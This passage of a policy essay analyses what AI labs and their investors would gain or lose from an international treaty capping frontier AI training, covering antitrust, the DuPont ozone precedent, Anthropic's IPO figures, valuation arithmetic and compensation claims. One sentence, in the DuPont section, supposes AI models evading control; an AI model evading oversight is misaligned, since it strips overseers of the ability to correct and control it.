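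Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They still largely decide what the auditors they promised can see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A treaty written into national law would answer that objection, since a company could not simply withdraw.

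Anthropic gave money to Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been one of the largest donors to its opponent, Leading the Future. Brockman's donations are personal and don't establish OpenAI's policy, but a senator could reasonably ask whether they indicate that policy better than OpenAI's public calls for regulation do.

### Conviction and self-interest

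Some of the concern is clearly sincere. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. People rarely say such things to sell their employer's product. But warnings about a product's power can also impress customers and investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it published its second essay, 11 days after they were listed. However, an index provider was adding the shares at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy.

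The two motives are hard to tell apart because so far they have mostly led labs to do the same things. Safety measures help Anthropic recruit, and after a public failure they help OpenAI reassure customers. The motives would lead to different actions if a treaty stopped a lab from training a profitable model that it believed was safe. A lab that cared only about its reputation would then look for a respectable reason to leave the treaty.

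### The terms that would matter

Labs would first want their rivals to face the same limits. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones. An American lab would probably insist that inspectors treat Chinese data centres the same as its own, and that the limits start on the same day in both countries. A ceiling that let others catch up would be harder for the leading lab to accept. Labs that train their models in several countries would also want one set of tests, since repeating tests for each government would add cost but little safety.

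Labs would also want a treaty to protect their secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company considers too sensitive to publish. An inspector would need that information to enforce a compute threshold. Anthropic has let METR, a trusted outsider it chose itself, see a great deal, but it would be very unlikely to give a Chinese official the same access. Inspectors could estimate a training run's size from the number of chips and their hours of use, without seeing how the model works. A lab would find that much easier to accept than a review of its code.

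A treaty could also solve a legal problem that labs cannot solve alone. Under American antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to develop products more slowly can look like an illegal restriction of output, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised the same problem after Anthropic suggested a coordinated, verified pause in June. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of his request within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

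David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says any lab can slow down without permission, according to the Hindustan Times. That is true of a single lab, but a lab that slows down alone gets the worst outcome. If Congress imposed the limit, labs would not need an agreement with each other, so most of the antitrust risk would disappear. Directors would also have a better defense if shareholders sued them for giving up profits. A general antitrust waiver would be riskier, because companies allowed to discuss training schedules in private could also discuss prices. To reduce that risk, officials could attend the meetings and publish what the companies agreed.

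Labs may ask for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting limits. Amodei instead wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This seems right, because a lab can stay under a training ceiling and still run its tests badly. A treaty could let courts treat compliance as evidence of care without making it a complete defence. Other labs might want more protection than that, especially if the treaty also made it easier for foreign victims to sue.

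### Thresholds that do more than protect incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's rules would strangle new companies, since only rich ones could afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller lab Cohere, asks why a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies should define the standards for everyone. This is a serious worry. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and half of revenue for one with $100 million.

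Amodei's proposals partly meet it, because they apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period would also fall mainly on labs that had just made a big advance. A ceiling on training would still shelter the leaders' existing models from new competitors. Negotiators could reduce this advantage in a few ways:

- Set the ceiling high enough for newcomers to build models as good as those already on sale, or make the leaders license theirs at a regulated price.
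- Charge labs for inspections in proportion to the computing power they use, so that the largest pay most.
- Keep people with a financial interest in any lab off the body that sets the thresholds.

The first option reduces safety because it allows more dangerous models to exist. The second would probably meet the least resistance, and a large lab that opposed it would weaken its claim to be acting for safety.

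### What DuPont did about ozone

In September Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. The chemical company DuPont is the best-known example of an industry leader that switched from opposing regulation to supporting it, but the rules it accepted did not come close to bankrupting it.

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975, a year after two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, the company promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then spent a decade disputing the evidence and opposing controls. Around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely, it stopped most of its research on substitutes. In 1986 it announced its support for an international limit.

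Even then DuPont resisted a full phase-out. On 4 March 1988, six months after governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol, it told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs altogether.

The evidence clearly mattered, given the timing, but so did money. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The substitutes cost more, so customers would not buy them until the law removed the cheaper product. An international rule also bound DuPont's European and Japanese competitors. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 while most other countries had not, and DuPont did not want more rules that applied only at home.

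AI labs fit this pattern unevenly. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a limit on frontier training would threaten a smaller part of their business than it would for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little except access to their models. Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals even though limits would threaten more of its business than Google's or Meta's, so conviction or reputation must explain some of the difference between the labs.

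Labs also have no substitute for the models a treaty would prohibit. They could keep selling existing models under a ceiling and save the cost of training new ones, but free models would gradually reach the ceiling too and push prices down. DuPont expected to be good at making the chemicals that would replace CFCs, whereas no lab has a clear lead in building a superintelligence that people can control. If one lab found a reliable method of control that its rivals lacked, it would probably become a strong supporter of a law requiring that method, and governments would have to ask whether the method was necessary.

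DuPont backed a modest limit on CFCs 18 months before it backed a phase-out, so a lab that now supports only shared tests might accept more later. DuPont moved fastest when scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer. A panel that included lab researchers and published evidence of models evading control could persuade labs in a similar way, though nobody can measure the harm from superintelligence before it exists.

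### An act that would show real support

The clearest sign of sincere support for a treaty would be a leading lab backing a binding limit that stopped its own next model. The lab would give up too much to do this just for publicity. Support from a trailing lab would be weaker evidence, because that lab gains when the leader has to stop. So would a leader's support for a ceiling far above anything it plans to train, because it would lose little.

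A frontier lab could support a treaty on the condition that its American and Chinese rivals follow the same rule. TechTrenches mocked Anthropic's June offer to slow down if everyone else did, arguing that one rival never would. That criticism is fair while each company decides for itself, but a treaty could require them all to slow down. The lab could prepare for a treaty by letting a joint American and Chinese team test a method of checking its training records on an old model whose secrets have lost most of their value.

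The new Congress will offer an early test of the labs' support. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have one that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes a pause, so he is very unlikely to support their bill. But he could name a threshold that the next Claude model would cross, and OpenAI could name a perplexity score that its next model would beat. Either company could then ask Congress to block training beyond that point until inspectors were satisfied, and spend its lobbying money on passing the measure.

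## What would lead investors to accept a treaty

A lab that asked Congress to block its own next model would cost its shareholders money. Investors cannot veto a treaty, but they can sell shares, refuse loans and fund campaigns against it. How strongly they opposed it would depend on what they held, because a limit that ruined a venture fund might barely affect a lender.

### Five kinds of investor

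Venture funds buy into young companies and usually aim to sell within about ten years. A few enormous successes pay for all the failures, so a cap on what AI can do threatens the successes these funds depend on. But some funds will soon be able to sell. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and most earlier holders can sell within 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A fund that plans to sell by next summer cares far more about how a treaty affects the share price before then than about AI in 2040, which hardly matters to it.

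Shareholders of cloud and chip companies could lose twice from a treaty that limits AI labs, because these companies both sell to the labs and own parts of them. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. PitchBook (2026) noted before the listing that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic's revenue and ownership would suffer together. Conversely, a limit that hurt Anthropic would reduce both Amazon's sales and the value of its stake.

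Lenders to data centres get the same interest whether AI turns out to be merely useful or world-changing, so a limit on training would cost them nothing as long as the tenants kept paying rent. They could lose a great deal if the limit emptied the buildings, because used AI chips make poor collateral when nobody wants them. Morgan Stanley forecast in July 2025 that private lenders would supply about $800 billion for data centres by 2028, and that October Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion venture, funded mostly with borrowed money, to build a campus in Louisiana.

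Pension funds own a little of almost everything, so they have a lot to lose from a fall in AI shares, which produced nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains this year, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. But they also own the banks, hospitals and power companies that an AI disaster would damage. Suppose AI companies make up 35% of a fund and a treaty cuts their value by 20%. The fund loses 7%, so it comes out ahead on average if the treaty lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about 7 percentage points. An investor who owned only AI shares would need a reduction of more than about 20 points.

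Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of governments that may also have to decide whether to sign a treaty. Singapore's GIC, for example, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### What the money depends on

Anthropic's prospectus and listing provide unusually detailed figures for a frontier lab.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
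| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Annualised revenue, end of October | About $81 billion | Company's projection from recent sales, unaudited |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Money raised in November, including $26 billion from six technology companies | $107.3 billion | Offer price times shares sold |
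| Value at the offer price of $83 | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with employees' options and similar rights | Market price |
| Agreed purchases and leases, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion | Signed contracts |

SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June, but that includes its rocket and satellite businesses. The largest technology companies' capital spending is of the same order. Brookings estimates it at more than $700 billion this year, and UBS at up to $1.8 trillion next year.

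Anthropic has committed to payments equal to about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. Only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, and the company had roughly $237 billion in cash after the listing, so it could survive a pause of a year or two. It could not pay the rest without growing. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* reports that the company will owe many of these payments even if demand falls short.

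Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that rivals will win if Anthropic does not achieve it. If he is right, a treaty against superintelligence would ban the core of the plan that shareholders have just invested in.

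By a rough calculation, about $790 billion of Anthropic's $1.1 trillion price depends on models that do not exist yet. Suppose Anthropic could earn $30 billion a year from its present models if it stopped paying to develop new ones, and that this income would shrink by 30% a year as rivals overtook it. At a 12% discount rate, that income would be worth 30 / (0.12 + 0.30) = $71 billion. Present models and cash together then account for about $310 billion of the price.

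A ceiling on training would also stop American and Chinese rivals from releasing better models, so Anthropic's existing income might shrink by only 10% a year. That income would then be worth $136 billion. If the ceiling were permanent, shareholders would still lose about two-thirds of the company's value, and more if Anthropic had to pay for computing power it no longer needed.

| Rule | Income from existing models | Value of future models | Who would lose most |
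|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training but not on use | Continues, and may last longer | Mostly lost while the limit lasts | Owners of leading labs and chip makers |
| Full pause in training and new releases | Continues, but labs cannot update their products | Delayed, or lost if the pause becomes permanent | The same owners, and lenders to unfinished data centres |
| Licence for each powerful model | Little change | Delayed by months, or lost if regulators refuse | Smaller labs and their venture funds |
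| Tax on AI sales | Falls by whatever labs cannot pass on to customers | Falls similarly | All shareholders, lenders much less |

A tax on sales could take a larger share of profit than its rate suggests. If a lab keeps $30 of profit from every $100 of sales and cannot raise its prices, a 10% tax on sales takes a third of its profit. But shareholders would keep the chance of enormous growth, so most would probably prefer a tax to a ceiling. However, a tax would do much less about superintelligence than a ceiling would.

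### A valuation with and without a treaty

Delaying income lowers its present value even if none of it is lost. At a 12% discount rate, a two-year delay cuts that value by about 20% (1 / 1.12² ≈ 0.80).

A treaty might also make the income safer. Take a cash flow of 1 next year that grows by 5% a year, with a constant yearly risk that investors lose everything. Its value is:

*1 / (discount rate + annual risk of total loss − growth)*

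Suppose an AI investment pays $1 next year, its payments grow 5% a year, and investors discount them at 12%. Without a treaty, and with a 4% annual risk of total loss, the investment is worth 1 / (0.12 + 0.04 − 0.05) = $9.1. If a treaty cuts the risk to 1%, the value rises to 1 / 0.08 = $12.5, but a two-year delay in payments reduces this to 12.5 / 1.13² = $9.8, where the 13% combines the discount rate with the remaining risk. Investors therefore gain about 8%. Under these assumptions, they gain only if the risk without a treaty is above about 3.2% a year.

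The result changes quickly with the length of the delay:

| Delay | Value with a treaty | Yearly risk above which the treaty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.1 | 2.0% |
| 2 years | 9.8 | 3.2% |
| 4 years | 7.7 | 6.0% |
| 10 years | 3.7 | 20% |

A decades-long halt, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, would almost never make financial sense for an investor. Investors who supported one would need a reason other than money, such as wanting to stay alive.

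Even in the two-year case, an investor would have to be fairly pessimistic to accept the treaty, because a risk of 3.2% a year adds up to 28% over a decade. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That is about 1.1% to 2.8% a year over ten years, which is not quite enough. But shareholders can also lose everything in other ways, for example if a lawsuit after an accident bankrupts the company or the government takes it over. The treaty must also cut the risk by enough, since the value would fall to 8.5 if the risk fell only from 4% to 2%.

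The calculation assumes that share prices reflect the risk. If buyers ignore it, they will value the same cash flow at 1 / 0.07 = 14.3 and see only the 20% cost of the delay. An owner who planned to sell to such buyers would oppose the treaty even if he feared catastrophe. Investors cannot easily rely on insurance instead of a treaty. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

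### What share prices show so far

OpenAI had no listed shares when it paused in August and September, so there was no share price to measure investors' reaction. Microsoft and other listed companies that own parts of labs have so many other businesses that their share prices are a poor measure of a pause's effect.

The chip restrictions that Washington announced on 16 November seem a better test, since they reduced the potential market for AI computing. Nvidia fell 4.1% that day and an index of chip companies fell 5.3%, according to *KI-Chips*, a German market report. NDTV Profit's *AI Trade Cracks* reports that the chip makers AMD and Micron fell 5.2%, and that the data-centre companies Applied Digital and Core Scientific fell 8% and 5% respectively.

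However, investors had other worries at the time. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after admitting an affair with a former executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Nvidia was due to report its results the next day, and many investors already doubted that companies could keep spending so much on AI. The rule also explains the details of the selloff poorly. Nvidia, whose chips the rule mainly concerns, fell less than the index. Applied Digital and Core Scientific are American, and the rule lets companies with American headquarters keep supplying without a licence. Some chip shares recovered part of their losses in after-hours trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Ease Overnight After Selloff On New US Chip Restrictions*.

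Chinese technology shares fell in the same week, and The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) lists four pressures on them, including a shareholder lawsuit against Alibaba. Export controls are a poor substitute for a treaty in any case, because they aim to hold China back while American companies carry on.

Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), suggests another reason for weak chip shares, which is that investors may be moving on from "compute at any cost" and starting to value what the computing achieves. If so, a training limit would worry investors somewhat less, since labs could still find better uses for the models they have. But Ezekowitz also expects Anthropic to capture a large part of the gains from AI, which probably assumes better models.

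Anthropic's listing shows that a lab can promise restraint and still raise money. Its executives told buyers that AI might threaten humanity and that the company had limited the release of one model, Mythos, which may have reduced its revenue. By the fourth day of investor meetings, orders covered about six times the shares on offer, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training for as long as safety required and not to bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price even though American indexes had reached seven-month lows.

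This is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence that shareholders would accept a treaty. Investors bought only about 7% of the company, so the most optimistic ones may have set the price. The buyers may also have ignored the promise, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Investors have also lived through larger swings than a two-year delay would cause. Anthropic's expected value fell from $2 trillion in early October to $1.5 trillion at the offer price, then briefly returned to $2 trillion on the first day. A 20% loss is painful, but shareholders in AI companies chose a risky business. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that people betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

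### Votes and political money

Outside shareholders could hardly stop a determined lab from supporting a treaty. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, asks who would keep the authority to slow development afterwards. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), that authority rests with the seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote through a company, and a trust that elects most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the good of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to discount the shares, though demand for them in November makes any discount hard to see.

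Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, where he owns about 13% of the shares but controls 61% of the votes. That control would also let him oppose a treaty that most of his shareholders wanted.

Shareholder votes at technology companies have mostly concerned disclosure. In February 2024, for example, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal for a report on its use of AI. That suggests many large funds want more information about AI, but it doesn't show whether they would accept lower profits.

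Campaign spending shows more about what owners want from government. The AI industry funded two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First, which together spent about $117 million on the midterms. A venture firm such as Andreessen's, with stakes in many start-ups, has good reason to want light rules, while a leading lab such as Anthropic may gain from stricter ones. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it expects to keep supporting political groups. Investors also face opponents with money, since by August candidates of both parties had spent over $35 million on advertisements against data centres, according to the same article.

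If a treaty cut Anthropic's value by 20%, its owners alone would lose $220 billion, nearly 2,000 times what both networks spent. A serious proposal for a training limit would therefore probably attract far more opposition money than the midterms did. Anthropic expects up to a fifth of its new shares to go to individual investors, and index funds will soon have to buy more of them. Politicians who vote for a limit in 2028 would then reduce the savings of millions of voters as well as the wealth of a few venture capitalists.

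### Making the losses bearable

Investors already face a considerable risk of unpredictable regulatory intervention. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any lab could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News). It also fears that its views on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action" against it alone, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A treaty that set out the rules in advance could reduce both risks, and some investors might accept a known cost in return.

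Equal treatment would probably win the most support from owners of leading labs, for the same reason the labs want it. Restrictions on competitors can even raise a lab's value. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued before Anthropic's listing that weaker open models would leave the company closer to a monopoly or duopoly, and that this "bodes really well" for its share sale. Governments should therefore be suspicious if investors are too enthusiastic about a licence scheme.

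Letting companies keep selling existing models would matter most to lenders, because that income pays the rent on data centres. It would also help cloud companies, which could serve customers with chips built for training. A model already on sale may turn out to be unsafe, so regulators would need the power to withdraw it.

Advance notice of a treaty's limits lets investors recover part of what they have spent. If chips last five years and lose value evenly, an owner who gets two years' notice has written off 40% of the chips' cost before the limit starts. The November chip rule gave data-centre operators with affected customers 90 days to apply for licences, which is long enough to complete the paperwork but too short to change a business. But notice also gives labs a reason to train the largest models they can before the deadline. Negotiators could avoid this by freezing training runs first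 and phasing in the limits on chips and buildings.

Governments could afford to compensate investors for money already spent, but not for profits they had hoped to make. The $220 billion in the example covers a fifth of one company's value, and it would pay investors for profits that might never have come. One way to calculate compensation for past spending is to multiply an asset's cost by the share of its working life that remains and the share of its income that the treaty removes. For a $10 billion data centre halfway through its life that lost 40% of its rent, compensation would be $10 billion × 0.5 × 0.4 = $2 billion. It should cover only assets that companies ordered before negotiations began, because otherwise they would build more in order to claim.

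The AI industry could fund compensation for data centre owners. When the United States ended its tobacco quotas in 2004, it promised quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years and raised the money from a levy on tobacco companies. An AI levy would similarly take money from companies that could still sell their models and give it to owners of data centres that were no longer needed.

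A treaty should also settle who pays under long computing contracts. If a new law let Anthropic cancel part of its $895 billion of commitments, its shareholders would gain and its suppliers' shareholders and lenders would lose. If the law left the contracts alone, the reverse would happen. Splitting the loss would at least avoid giving either group the whole loss as a reason to fight the treaty.

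### Claims for compensation

American investors would have to rely mainly on the US Constitution, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. But the government often owes nothing when it only restricts what owners may do. In 1920 the Supreme Court let Congress ban the sale of weak beer immediately, without paying a brewery that had relied on the earlier law. A training limit looks more like that ban than a seizure, although a court might be more sympathetic to an owner who had lost almost everything.

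The government could also take control of a lab. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that two special shares together control Anthropic but carry no right to its profits. The government might owe far less than the company's market value if it seized only those two. Ordinary shareholders would have a weak claim because Anthropic had warned them that its directors might put other interests first. Porcaro thinks a court might be sceptical of such a seizure and does not expect one soon. But the risk of one gives shareholders another reason to prefer a limit written into law, which would at least leave them owning a working business.

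Foreign investors may also be able to seek compensation under investment treaties. More than 2,000 of these treaties let a company from one country bring a claim against another country's government before an international tribunal. They typically require governments to give foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment" and to compensate them for expropriation, which can include rules that destroy an investment's value. The United States and China have no such treaty with each other, so a Chinese shareholder in an American lab could not use one directly. Singaporean investors, however, can bring claims against the United States under a 2004 trade agreement.

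Governments usually win investment claims over health or safety rules that apply equally to everyone. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made with its methanol, and lost in 2005. The risk is greater when a government has just encouraged the investment. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear reactors in 2010 and reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident a few months later. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim, and in 2021 Germany settled with it and three other operators for about €2.4 billion. A government that encourages data centres and soon afterwards restricts them could face similar claims.

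The treaty's members could exclude such claims by agreeing that its limits override their investment treaties. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, let its members block claims against tobacco controls. Foreign investors would be more likely to accept an exclusion if it came with the compensation fund, since otherwise they would lose both their money and the right to claim compensation.

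### Governments that are also shareholders

Sovereign funds complicate this further, because a government could vote for the treaty and then sue over its effects through its fund. US-style trade agreements generally protect investments by state-owned bodies. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, the main forum for such claims, is more restrictive. Its tribunals have asked whether a state-owned investor acted commercially or as an arm of its government. A fund that bought shares for profit would probably qualify, but one that bought them to secure a national supply of chips might not.

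A government's investments can also influence its position. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion. If a fifth of it were in companies exposed to AI and a treaty reduced their value by 20%, Norway would lose about $80 billion, roughly a sixth of its annual GDP and far more than any inspection would cost it. Norway would lose this money whether or not it signed, so the loss gives it a reason to oppose creating a treaty but not to stay outside one. Norway's prime minister nevertheless helped launch the Call for Control, so the fund's holdings do not seem to determine government policy, though the Call contains no limits on training.

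The Gulf states might react differently, because they invested in labs partly for access and influence. Letting their data centres keep running permitted work would protect some of both, whereas cash would compensate their funds but not restore their governments' influence.

Negotiations would also give some governments information they could trade on. A finance minister who knew that a training limit was coming could have the state's investment fund sell its AI shares before pension funds heard the news. Each participating government could reduce this risk by publishing its fund's AI holdings before talks begin and barring the fund from trading them until the treaty text is public. If a government refused, savers in other countries would question its reasons.
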